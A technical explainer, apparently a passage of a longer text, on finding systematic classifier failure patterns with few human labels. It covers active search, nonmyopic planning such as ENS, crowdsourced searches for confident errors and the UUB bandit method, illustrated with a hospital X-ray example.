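# Active search for systematic failure patterns in datasets under a limited annotation budget

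## Finding patterns of error when each label costs money

Active search for failure patterns tests a trained machine-learning model by looking for groups of similar inputs that the model gets wrong for a shared reason. It aims to do this with far fewer human judgements than a full check of the data would take. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs, X-rays or online comments into categories. To check whether a classifier has erred on an input, someone has to supply the correct category, called the true label. People who can do so are often scarce and expensive, so the search is limited to a fixed number of labels, called its budget. After each label, an algorithm chooses the next input for a person to label.

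### The query loop

Suppose a hospital has bought a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The hospital has 6,000 unlabelled X-rays of its own patients, and a radiologist has time to check 600 of them. The hospital cannot alter the classifier, but it wants to know which kinds of patients the classifier fails on.

There is good reason to expect a model that detects collapsed lungs to fail on a particular kind of X-ray. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes models for this task that relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert as part of the treatment. These models often missed a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed no drain, meaning the patient had not yet been treated. If most of the collapsed lungs in a test set come with drains, overall accuracy will look fine despite this failure.

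Labelling the hospital's whole pool (the fixed collection of items from which the search can choose) would settle the matter, but it would be expensive. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to adopt medical AI, puts the labelling of one sample at 22 minutes of a radiologist's time, or 16.28 Canadian dollars. At that rate, the pool would take 2,200 hours and cost nearly 98,000 dollars. Other tasks are faster. For *S-Chain* (2025), a dataset of brain scans, three doctors needed an estimated 600 hours to label 12,000 images, or about three minutes per image. At that pace, the hospital's pool would still take 300 hours.

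The search begins by running the classifier once over all 6,000 X-rays to get a predicted label for each, which costs almost nothing. The algorithm then picks an X-ray for the radiologist to label, which counts as one query. If the radiologist's label differs from the prediction, the item is an error. The algorithm records the outcome, revises its estimate of how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each unlabelled X-ray, and picks again, until it has used all 600 queries. In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) ran this loop in batches of 25 images, so a budget of 600 would take 24 rounds. They assumed that the classifier stays the same throughout, since otherwise the patterns would shift during the search. The loop as described also treats every label from the radiologist as correct, and wrong labels make the search harder.

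### Why one error points to others

The algorithm can learn about other X-rays from one label only if it has a measure of how similar they are. The usual measure comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item. Nguyen and Nguyen used 512 numbers per image, taken from inside the classifier. Each list gives the coordinates of a point, and a good embedding puts similar images at nearby points, so images of one kind form a cluster. When the radiologist finds that the classifier missed a collapsed lung in an X-ray without a drain, the algorithm raises its error estimate for nearby points.

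All of this assumes that errors of one kind lie near each other. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier can ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels white dogs as cats with high confidence. Because white dogs resemble one another, finding one such mistake makes the next one easier to find.

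Lakkaraju and colleagues add the condition that the features the algorithm uses to compare items must capture what the errors have in common. Otherwise, the errors already found don't help locate others, and no algorithm can beat blind search. If an embedding didn't encode the chest drain, the X-rays without drains would be scattered among all the others, and the radiologist's 600 labels would reveal some errors but no pattern. How often real embeddings meet this condition is an empirical question.

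Not every error belongs to a pattern. In one of the 15 pools in Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments, the classifier got 572 of 6,088 photographs wrong. Four groups stand out among the errors: blonde girls with tanned skin, girls wearing earrings, photographs taken at a tilt, and photographs with dark backgrounds. But the ratio Nguyen and Nguyen report for this pool implies that only about 75 of the errors fall in those groups. The other 500 or so are scattered errors, which belong to no failure pattern.

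Choosing the next query is difficult because the algorithm must balance exploitation and exploration. Suppose that after 100 queries the radiologist has found three errors close together. The algorithm can exploit this finding by querying right beside them to see whether they belong to a larger pattern, or it can explore a part of the pool where nobody has labelled anything, in case a different pattern lies there. Either choice uses one label. A search that only exploits may spend its whole budget around three unrelated errors that happened to be close together, while one that only explores will find single errors across the pool but never enough in one place to confirm a pattern.

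### Accuracy, retraining and failure patterns

A hospital that can afford 600 labels could use them for several purposes, and which X-rays it should label depends on the purpose.

It might want to know how accurate the classifier is on its own patients. The obvious procedure is to label 600 X-rays at random and count. Over many repetitions the overestimates and underestimates would cancel, so the procedure is unbiased, though any single result can be well off. Going after likely errors instead would ruin the estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that the items on which a model is least certain tend to be harder than average, so the error rate among them overstates the rate in the pool. Their remedy is to let the algorithm favour such items, but at random and with probabilities that it records, and to weight the results afterwards. With N items in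 the pool and M labels to spend, the m-th labelled item gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the algorithm picked it. If all remaining items had the same chance, q equals 1/(N − m + 1), the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the algorithm gave the first X-ray it picked twice that chance, the weight is 0.55. On simpler image datasets Kossen and colleagues needed roughly a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on a harder one about half. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, lower the variance further by bringing in a second model. They use its cheap predictions to work out in advance part of the variation in the losses, and subtract that part in a way that adds no bias.

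Both of these methods resemble a search for failure patterns in that they direct many queries to regions where the model is probably wrong. But a hundred scattered errors lower accuracy by the same amount as a hundred errors of one kind, so distinguishing them doesn't improve an accuracy estimate. The weighting also requires that every item keep some chance of selection, whereas a pattern search can abandon a region once it seems free of errors.

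The hospital might instead want a better classifier. Active learning serves that purpose. People label a small batch of items that look informative, developers retrain the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that it remains a limiting factor. Among 33 recent active-learning projects, the most common way to pick items was by the model's uncertainty about them.

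Uncertainty is a poor guide to failure patterns, as the white dog shows. The classifier's confidence is high there, so a rule that selects uncertain items for labeling will skip the picture. Lakkaraju and colleagues call an error made with high confidence an unknown unknown, and they argue that active learning cannot be used to discover such errors for this reason. Retraining the model between rounds is also a problem, because a partly confirmed pattern may change or disappear after the next round.

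A search for failure patterns aims to describe where a fixed model fails. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, distinguishes a failure case, a single input with a wrong output, from a failure mode, a structured set of inputs on which the model fails consistently. The goal is to find failure modes. The user decides how many errors are enough to establish one. Nguyen and Nguyen, who formally define a failure pattern as a group of linked errors, required ten in their experiments. How the user then acts on a pattern depends on the case. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients. A children's hospital should probably not deploy it, while the model's developers could collect more training data from that age group.

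### What the annotator has to judge

The hospital's pool has no true labels, and each query pays for one. Most queries find no error. In the pool of photographs with 572 errors, more than nine out of ten randomly chosen queries would show that the classifier was right.

Other datasets come with labels. An archive of old X-rays, for example, may include the final diagnoses, so a program can list every error a model makes on them in seconds. But nobody has recorded which errors belong together. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formalizes the task of finding these groups, and defines a slice as a subset of the data that shares a characteristic. Given a fixed model and a labelled validation set, the task is to find slices whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin, and whose members are coherent enough for a person to interpret. The validation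 set must be separate from the training data because modern models fit their training data almost perfectly, and the few errors left there are a poor guide to errors on other data.

Several methods look for patterns of error without an annotator, by searching an embedding for regions where errors are dense. According to Stanford AI Lab, the slices they return often match no concept that an expert would recognise. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) therefore brings back an annotator, who judges whether errors are of the same kind. In one example, the language model GPT-5 was asked whether London or Montreal is further north and wrongly chose Montreal, perhaps because it treats cold cities as northern ones. A search algorithm could then propose a second question that GPT-5 also got wrong, such as whether one travels north or south from Ulaanbaatar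 to Paris, to which it answered "South". The annotator confirms that this is the same sort of mistake, and the algorithm uses that answer to refine the slice.

The word "query" therefore refers to two different questions put to the annotator. When labels are hidden, the annotator says what the item is, and the answer shows whether the model erred. In Nguyen and Nguyen's version, a program then checks whether enough linked errors have accumulated. When the labels are already known, the annotator says whether an item belongs to the slice, and the search can exclude from the start everything the model got right.

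### How far random checking gets

The natural rival to any of these algorithms is to pick items at random. Take a failure pattern with 40 members in the pool of 6,000, and suppose that the radiologist must find ten of them before the hospital accepts that the pattern is real. Labelling 600 X-rays at random gives each member a 10% chance of selection, so the radiologist finds four on average. The number found, X, follows (very nearly) a binomial distribution:

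P(X = k) = C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k)

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 40. Summing the probabilities for k = 0 to 9 gives 0.995, which leaves about 0.005 for ten or more. The same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 in place of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.73 and leaves 0.27. The binomial formula is exact only when selections are independent. Drawing without replacement makes them slightly dependent, but this hardly matters with 40 members among 6,000 items.

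| Share of pool labelled | Labels | Members found on average | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 8 | 27% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 10 | 56% |
| 30% | 1,800 | 12 | 80% |

Smaller patterns are much harder to find. The four patterns in the pool of photographs average about 19 members each. For a pattern of that size, the chance of finding ten members is about four in a million after labelling 10% of the pool, and only 0.16% after labelling 20%.

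Nguyen and Nguyen tested random sampling on all 15 of their pools, each of about 6,000 images. On average, it confirmed 1% of the patterns with 10% of a pool labelled, and 6% with 20% labelled. The 6% is well below the 27% in the table, partly because their patterns vary in size and partly because confirming a pattern required ten members that were linked to one another as close neighbours. A sparse random sample seldom includes close neighbours. One pool, in which most errors belonged to patterns, raised the average. Labelling 20% of it at random confirmed 48% of its patterns, while in 12 of the other 14 pools the figure was 6% or less.

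A rough calculation shows how many labels steering the queries could save. Random picking takes about 146 queries on average to find the first of the 40 members. If half of the items queried around it were also members, finding the nine others needed would take about 18 more queries. The total would be around 165 labels, whereas random checking needs about 1,500 for slightly better than even odds of finding ten members. However, the radiologist cannot tell which error is the first member of a pattern. In a pool with as many errors as the photographs, those 146 queries would also turn up about 13 other errors, most of them scattered, and checking whether each one belongs to a pattern would mean paying for labels around it.

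## Planning a search with a fixed number of queries

How many queries the radiologist should use to follow up a first error depends on how many are left. Researchers have worked out this dependence for a more general problem called active search, which aims to find as many members of a rare class as possible with a fixed number of queries. These members, called targets, might be compounds that bind to a protein or fraudulent transactions. In the hospital's case, they are the X-rays the classifier gets wrong.

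### The best policy

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) scores a finished search by the number of targets it found. A probability model supplies p(x), the chance that an unqueried item x is a target given all the answers so far. The model's accuracy doesn't count toward the score, so a search can succeed even if the model is still badly wrong about large parts of the pool at the end.

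A policy is a rule for choosing the next query, and the best policy maximises the expected final count. Write V(D, b) for the number of further targets that the best policy expects to find when the answers so far are D and b queries remain. Then V(D, 0) = 0, and

V(D, b) = max over x of { p(x) × [1 + V(D plus "x is a target", b − 1)] + (1 − p(x)) × V(D plus "x is not a target", b − 1) }

With one query left, the search selects the item with the highest p(x). With two left, it considers both possible labels for every candidate, updates the probabilities for each label, and finds the best last query in each case. A candidate can therefore be chosen because of what its label would reveal about other items, so the method needs no separate exploration term.

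Suppose a pool contains many isolated items, each an error with probability 0.4 independently of the rest. It also contains a cluster of ten items, which are all errors with probability 0.3 and all correct otherwise. With one query left, an isolated item is the better choice, because its probability of being an error is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

With b queries left, querying only isolated items yields 0.4b errors on average. The alternative is to test one item of the cluster first. If it is an error, the remaining queries go to the rest of the cluster and all of them succeed, for a total of b (as long as b is at most ten). If it isn't, b − 1 queries remain for isolated items. The average is

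0.3 × b + 0.7 × 0.4 × (b − 1) = 0.58b − 0.28

which is higher than 0.4b from b = 2 on. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a cluster that has only a 0.1 chance of consisting of errors.

| Queries left | Isolated items only | Cluster first (chance 0.3) | Cluster first (chance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.62 | 1.94 |
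| 10 | 4.0 | 5.52 | 4.24 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 9.52 | 8.24 |

The less likely cluster is worth testing only when at least seven queries remain. The same item, with the same probability, can therefore be worth querying early in a search but not near the end. The gain from testing a cluster stops growing once the remaining budget exceeds the cluster's size. With ten or more queries left, testing the likelier cluster adds 1.52 errors.

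### Looking a few steps ahead

Nobody can compute the best policy for a realistic budget. Each step of lookahead multiplies the work by 2n, where n is the number of unqueried items, so planning ℓ steps takes time on the order of (2n)^ℓ. For the hospital's 6,000 X-rays, planning three steps requires checking about 1.7 trillion cases. For all 600 queries, the number of cases has more than 2,400 digits.

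The usual substitute is to choose each query as if only a few remained. A one-step policy, also called greedy, always picks the item most likely to be a target. Garnett and colleagues made slightly longer lookahead practical by discarding any item whose current probability is so low that even the most favourable follow-up could not make it the best choice. On a collection of 38,079 computer science papers, this cut the time to choose one query with three-step lookahead from an estimated 146 days to 15 seconds. Four-step lookahead took about 12 minutes instead of an estimated 30,500 years.

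The targets in that collection were 2,198 papers from the NIPS conference. To estimate p(x), Garnett and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each paper, added 0.1 to the number of known targets among them, and divided by one plus the number of labelled neighbours. A paper with no labelled neighbours gets 0.1, and one whose only labelled neighbour is a target gets 0.55. Starting from one known target and making 500 queries, the one-step policy found 167 NIPS papers on average, the two-step policy 180 and the three-step policy 187, whereas random picking would find about 29.

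Most of the benefit in this test came from using the model at all, and the extra steps added 12%. But short lookahead can fail badly. In the example above, a two-step policy compares the options as if two queries were left, whatever the real budget, so it passes over the less likely cluster as long as isolated items remain. Any policy that looks up to five steps ahead does the same. Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two lookahead lengths, there are problems in which the longer lookahead finds arbitrarily many times as many targets as the shorter one. Their proof uses the fact that a policy looking ℓ steps ahead cannot distinguish a cluster of ℓ linked items from a larger one.

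### A limit on every fast algorithm

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) proved a stronger result in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*. They assume that an algorithm can learn about the problem only by having the model compute the probability that an item x is a target given a set of answers D. Each such computation counts as one unit of computing, and D must contain fewer answers than the budget allows. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time policy (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee any fixed fraction, even 1%, of the best policy's expected number of targets on every problem.

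The proof uses a pool in which a large set of targets is hidden and other items encode its location. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, give a version that can be built at different sizes. At one size, the pool has about 4.3 billion items and the budget is 512 queries. There are 65,536 clusters of 512 items each, and only one consists of targets. A separate group of 256 items, which look like many others in the pool, encodes in 16 bits which cluster it is. Labeling fewer than eight of these items reveals nothing about any one bit. With unlimited computing time, an algorithm could identify the 256 items from the probability model alone, use half its budget to label them and locate the target cluster, and collect 256 targets with the other half. A fast algorithm has almost no chance of choosing even eight of the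 right items.

*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) shows that the theorem still holds with a second, cheaper annotator who never makes a mistake, unless the number of queries to that annotator is exponentially large. These results concern the worst case, and pools of X-rays presumably contain no such codes. Jiang and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would permit a guarantee, so for now only experiments can show whether a fast method is good.

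### Treating the remaining queries as one batch

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), takes the whole remaining budget into account by simplifying what happens after the next query. It assumes that all later queries will be made at once, with no chance to learn from one before choosing another. The best such batch is easy to find, because it simply consists of the items with the highest probabilities. With b queries left, each candidate gets the score

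p(x) + expected value, over the two possible answers for x, of the sum of the b − 1 highest probabilities after that answer

In the example with five queries left, an item from the more likely cluster contributes 0.3 itself. If it is an error, the four best remaining probabilities are all 1, which contributes 0.3 × 4. If not, they are all 0.4, which contributes 0.7 × 1.6. The item's total score is 2.62, which equals the true value, while an isolated item scores 2.0.

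The score is exact here because nothing more can be learned after the first answer. If the pool held two such clusters, a searcher who failed with the first could test the second, and the true value would rise to 2.93. ENS would still give 2.62 because its imaginary batch doesn't allow for a second test. ENS can therefore underrate exploration, though it makes the right choice in this case. For the last two queries of any search, it always makes the same choice as the best policy. ENS needs no parameter for how much to explore, because its sum covers fewer items as the budget runs down, which reduces the weight given to exploration.

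Jiang and colleagues compared ENS with one-step and two-step lookahead on a slightly different version of the paper collection, on alloys that can form metallic glass, and on 120 drug-discovery problems. For the drug problems, they used two ways of describing the molecules. The table gives the average number of targets found in 500 queries.

| Task | Share of targets | One-step | Two-step | ENS |
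|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 5.5% | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| Alloys | 4% | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Drug compounds, first description | under 1.5% | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drug compounds, second description | under 1.5% | 255 | 261 | 276 |

Planning improved on the greedy policy everywhere, by 34% on the papers and by under 4% on the alloys. The greedy policy was already right in nine out of ten queries on the alloys, so there was little left to gain. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett, 2024) reports a larger difference on a task where the targets were pictures of three out of ten kinds of clothing. With 100 queries, the greedy policy found 52 targets and ENS found 88. Choosing the first 10 queries at random and the rest greedily found only 48. Greedy search tends to get stuck in one small region of targets, and it can get stuck in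 the same way when a model has several failure patterns.

ENS gains its advantage late in the search. When looking for papers, it trailed both lookahead policies for about the first 80 queries. Planning for a larger budget also slowed its early progress. After 100 queries, searches planned for 100 had found 31 papers on average, while those planned for 900 had found 26. By the end, the 900-query searches had found 308, compared with 287 for two-step lookahead. A hospital that plans for 600 labels but loses its radiologist after 80 could therefore do worse than if it had searched greedily.

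Labelling in batches also reduces the number of targets found, which matters because Nguyen and Nguyen queried 25 images at a time. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) extended ENS to batches and tested it on ten of the drug problems, again with 500 queries. Querying one at a time found 295 compounds. The best batch version found 289 in batches of 25 and 264 in batches of 100, while greedy search fell from 270 to 208 over the same range. The loss from batches of 25 is slight in these data, but in specially constructed problems the loss can grow almost in proportion to the batch size.

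Computing time is now less of an obstacle. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett trained a small neural network on artificial search problems to imitate ENS's choices. In the clothing task, the network found 86 targets, nearly as many as ENS. On a pool of 6.7 million molecules, it took 37 minutes per query, compared with an estimated ten hours for ENS.

### When repeated finds are worth less

A search that maximises a count will happily fill its budget from one rich cluster. Nguyen and Garnett therefore divide the targets into classes and let each further find in a class add less than the one before. The value of a search becomes

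u = f(m₁) + f(m₂) + … + f(m_K)

where m_c is the number of finds in class c, K is the number of target classes, and f rises ever more slowly. Their standard choice is f(m) = log(1 + m), with the natural logarithm. The first find in a class then adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.10. Ten finds in one class are worth 2.40 in total, and five in each of two classes 3.58.

This complicates planning, since the value of an item in the imaginary batch now depends on what else is in it. Nguyen and Garnett replace the expected reward for a class with the reward for the expected number of finds, which is simple to compute and never underestimates the expected reward when f has this shape. They build the batch one item at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most. Measured by this substitute reward, the batch is worth at least 63% of the best possible one. The hardness theorem still applies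 for any f that is positive and increasing, grows without limit, and has diminishing returns.

In a drug-discovery test with nine target classes and 500 queries, their method reached an average value of 23.4, compared with 19.1 for a greedy policy with the same reward and 13.8 for ENS. In counts, this means about 12 finds in a typical class (by geometric mean) with their method and between three and four with ENS. But their method found fewer compounds in total, 269 instead of 415. The better choice depends on what the finds are for. A hospital that wants to know how many ways its classifier fails would probably accept the lower total.

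### What changes when the targets are model errors

Nguyen and Garnett assume that the number of classes is known in advance, and they acknowledge that this will not hold in many applications. In their setting, each query also reveals the item's class, whereas the radiologist's label shows whether the classifier erred but not which pattern, if any, the error belongs to. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, the user does not know at the outset how many patterns or errors there are, or how many of the errors are scattered. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) comes closer to this situation, with searches in which the targets fall into families and the starting data show only some of those families. One of its tasks allows 50 measurements to find superconductors, including ones with crystal structures absent from the starting data.

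The reward is also questionable. Counting targets remains common, and *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) still uses it for searches in batches. But a scattered error then counts as much as the tenth member of a pattern, and later work on model errors rewards coverage of the pool instead. A logarithmic reward, which has diminishing returns, doesn't solve this either. If confirming a pattern takes ten linked errors, the first nine establish nothing without the tenth, but the logarithm gives the first the most credit and the tenth very little. A reward that jumps at the tenth error also lacks the shape that Nguyen and Garnett's approximation requires.

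Every search on real data described here also had the advantage of starting with at least one known target, whereas a hospital may have to find its first error itself.

The most serious doubt about planning ahead concerns the probability model. Jiang and colleagues warn in their 2018 paper that planning ahead might do harm if the model is wrong. In the cluster example, suppose the model treats the ten items as linked, but each is actually an error with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With five queries left, the plan is still to test one of them and, if it is an error, spend the other four on the cluster. The model predicts an average of 2.62 errors, but the true average is 0.3 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) + 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.78, which is less than the 2.0 from testing only isolated items. An embedding that places unrelated errors side by side would have this effect.

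Nguyen and Garnett's tests with clothing pictures show that the quality of the model can vary widely within a single dataset. They trained their nearest-neighbour model on 499 labelled pictures and checked the ten pictures it ranked as most likely to belong to a given class. On average, 81% were correct for bags but only 25% for T-shirts, which look much like the pullovers and shirts among the non-targets.

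## The first searches for confident mistakes, 2011 to 2017

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would misclassify with high confidence. Active search needs a probability for every item and usually at least one known target, but this early search needed neither because people did the searching. Lakkaraju and colleagues later used an algorithm to search for the same kind of errors, known as unknown unknowns.

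### Paying people to fool a classifier

Attenberg and colleagues studied two classifiers, one that kept advertisements off pages with hate speech and one that kept them off pages with adult content. When such a classifier passes a page of hate speech as harmless, usually nobody finds out. Checking pages at random is an impractical way to find these errors, because Attenberg and colleagues estimated that far less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. Even if the share were 0.1% and the classifier were right about 95% of the pages of each kind, a random check of 20,000 pages would find, on average, only one page of hate speech that the classifier had missed, along with about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

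Asking people to collect examples of hate speech doesn't solve the problem either. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, recalls that workers asked to supply example pages soon sent in pages much like those already collected. A classifier trained on such a collection did very well on held-out parts of it but failed on kinds of pages that the collection lacked.

Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find the classifier's errors. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained.

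Attenberg and colleagues had to revise the incentives several times. At first, workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Once the system showed them the classifier's decision immediately, they focused on the easier kind of error, harmless pages flagged as hate speech. Some submitted random pages and claimed the classifier was wrong about all of them. The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for each type of error, so that the system could reject irrelevant submissions immediately. Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less.

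For comparison, other people labelled a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, which was the standard check. In that sample, the adult-content classifier was wrong on 16% of the pages and the hate-speech classifier on 9%. Among the workers' submissions, the figures were over 25% and 27%. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the sample were near misses. The error rates among submissions overstate the workers' efficiency, because workers could see the classification and discard a page before submitting it, and nobody counted the discarded pages.

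To find out whether the errors had anything in common, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier only on pages the workers had found, holding some back to test it. It did well on those, which suggests that the errors were not isolated oddities. It did poorly on the pages from the standard check, and a classifier trained on those pages did poorly on the workers' pages, so the two methods had evidently found different kinds of pages.

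Part of this coherence may come from how people search. Ipeirotis reports that once workers found a gap, they kept probing it, for example with pornography in several languages. A collection built that way will look clustered even if most of the classifier's errors are scattered. The experiment is good evidence that clusters of confident errors exist, but we can't infer from it what share of all errors they contain. Ipeirotis also describes a payment rule that discourages repetition, with a high reward for a confident error of an unfamiliar kind and a medium one for an error the researchers could already predict. Nguyen and Garnett use diminishing returns for the same purpose in active search.

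Researchers continued to pay people to search for confident mistakes. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes an open challenge, running until April 2021, to find examples that models misclassify with confidence. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), a program learns simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and workers then look for examples that contradict a rule. A hospital can't send people out to look for X-rays, so it has to search the ones it already has.

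### Why low confidence is a poor guide

Annotators who label the items the classifier is least certain about miss confident errors such as the white dog, although Attenberg and colleagues concede that this approach would find the most errors.

With a fixed classifier, the annotator's answers don't change the order of the queue either. If the radiologist finds ten X-rays without drains in which the classifier confidently missed a collapsed lung, an eleventh such X-ray stays near the end of the queue, because the classifier's confidence in its prediction for that X-ray hasn't changed.

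Han, Dong and Demartini give figures for this effect in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021). They trained a classifier on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on these and on three classes it had never seen: airplanes, giraffes and clocks. It labelled one airplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999. Of its 558 errors, 529 came from the unseen classes, and their average confidence was 0.785, compared with 0.678 for the other 29. A search that starts with the least confident predictions therefore tends to reach the ordinary errors before the large systematic group.

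Current language models have the same weakness. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked models questions about texts that give familiar words a special meaning, without showing them the definitions. In one contract, for example, "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44% of the questions about redefined words in an invented vocabulary incorrectly, compared with 15% for words used in their usual sense. The model's stated confidence did not help identify these errors. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer about redefined words, the wrong answer had the lower confidence only 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

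The wording of answers is a little more informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40%. However, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss them.

### Handing the search to an algorithm

In a February 2017 conference paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe their method as the first algorithm for discovering unknown unknowns. It treats the classifier as a black box that returns only a category and a confidence score for each item. The searcher doesn't need to know how the classifier works or what data its developers trained it on. Lakkaraju and colleagues had in mind buyers such as hospitals and courts, which often have no access to this information.

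The user first picks a confidence threshold and a critical class, the category in which a wrong prediction would be serious. The pool consists of the items that the classifier assigned to that class with confidence above the threshold. A hospital worried about missed collapsed lungs would choose "no collapsed lung" and search only the X-rays that the classifier had confidently cleared. The pool therefore excludes false alarms and cases the classifier was unsure about.

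Each query of an item x earns a reward:

u(x) = [1 if x is an error, otherwise 0] − γ × cost(x)

The cost of a label lies between 0 and 1, and γ, also between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Lakkaraju and colleagues used γ = 0.2. They gave every image a cost of 1, so an error scored 0.8 and a correct prediction −0.2. When all labels cost the same and their number is fixed, the best search is the one that finds the most errors. For texts, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and the algorithm received an item's cost only after querying it.

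The goal is nearly the same as in active search, but the method is simpler. It sorts the pool into groups and learns which groups contain the most errors, rather than estimating a probability for each item.

### Dividing the pool

The sorting happens once, before the annotator labels anything. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this stage descriptive space partitioning (DSP) and each resulting group a partition. DSP groups items that have similar features and confidence scores, since the classifier probably treated them alike.

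A standard data-mining program first lists candidate patterns, which are short combinations of conditions such as "no chest drain and age under 40". Each pattern q covers the items that satisfy it and has a weight:

g(q) = λ₁ × (feature distances within the group) − λ₂ × (feature distances to other groups) + λ₃ × (confidence distances within the group) − λ₄ × (confidence distances to other groups) + λ₅ × (number of conditions)

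The λs are adjustable constants. A low weight means the group is compact, stands apart from the others and has a short description. DSP looks for a set of patterns that covers every item with the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues approximate the solution by repeatedly adding the pattern that covers the most uncovered items per unit of weight.

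Suppose "no chest drain" covers 300 X-rays and has a weight of 100, while "no chest drain and age under 40" covers 120 of the same X-rays and has a weight of 30. The ratios of X-rays to weight are 3 and 4, so DSP selects the narrower pattern first. The broader pattern would then add only 180 new X-rays, which lowers its ratio to 1.8, and another pattern may now have a higher ratio. If several selected patterns cover the same item, DSP assigns it to the one with the nearest centre.

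For set cover problems in general, this greedy procedure gives a total weight of at most about ln N times the minimum, where N is the number of items. For 6,000 items, ln N is 8.7, so the guarantee is loose. It also requires positive weights, which the two subtracted terms in g don't ensure by themselves. More importantly, the guarantee is about how compact and distinct the partitions are, so a partitioning with the minimum weight could still spread the errors evenly across the partitions.

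One practical advantage is that every partition comes with a description, which a list of error images doesn't provide. A user who learns that errors are common in "no chest drain and age under 40" knows what to look for.

### Choosing a partition to query

The second stage treats the partitions as the arms of a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown odds, who has to find out which one pays best while playing. Here, pulling an arm means labelling a random item from one partition, and the payout is the reward u. The algorithm, Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB), first queries one item from each partition. After that, it always queries the partition with the highest score. Leaving aside a refinement for partitions that run low, the score of partition i is

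score(i) = mean reward in i + √(2 × ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of queries so far and nᵢ is the number in partition i. This is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which ranks each arm by an optimistic estimate of its reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for partitions with few queries and shrinks as labels accumulate. (Thompson sampling, a common alternative, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one.)

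Suppose that after 100 queries the search has found 12 errors in 40 queries to partition A and one error in 5 queries to partition B. Ignoring costs, the mean rewards are 0.30 and 0.20. The bonuses are 0.48 and 1.36, so A scores 0.78 and B 1.56, and the next query goes to B. If one item in five in B continues to be an error, B will get about 23 more queries before A overtakes it. The rule thus uses many queries to check that B's mean reward is lower. With dozens of partitions and a few hundred labels, the bonuses can outweigh the differences in mean reward and spread the queries fairly evenly.

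Each query removes an item from its partition, so the partition's error rate can change, whereas a slot machine's odds stay the same. For example, a partition might have 50 items, 20 of them errors. If the first 25 queries find 15 errors, only 5 remain among the other 25 items. The error rate has then fallen to 20%, but the mean reward is still 0.60.

Lakkaraju and colleagues respond by giving older observations less weight. An existing method, discounted UCB, multiplies the weight of every observation by a fixed factor at each step of the search, and the user has to choose the factor. UUB calculates the weight from the partition itself:

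weight = items remaining now / items remaining just after the observation

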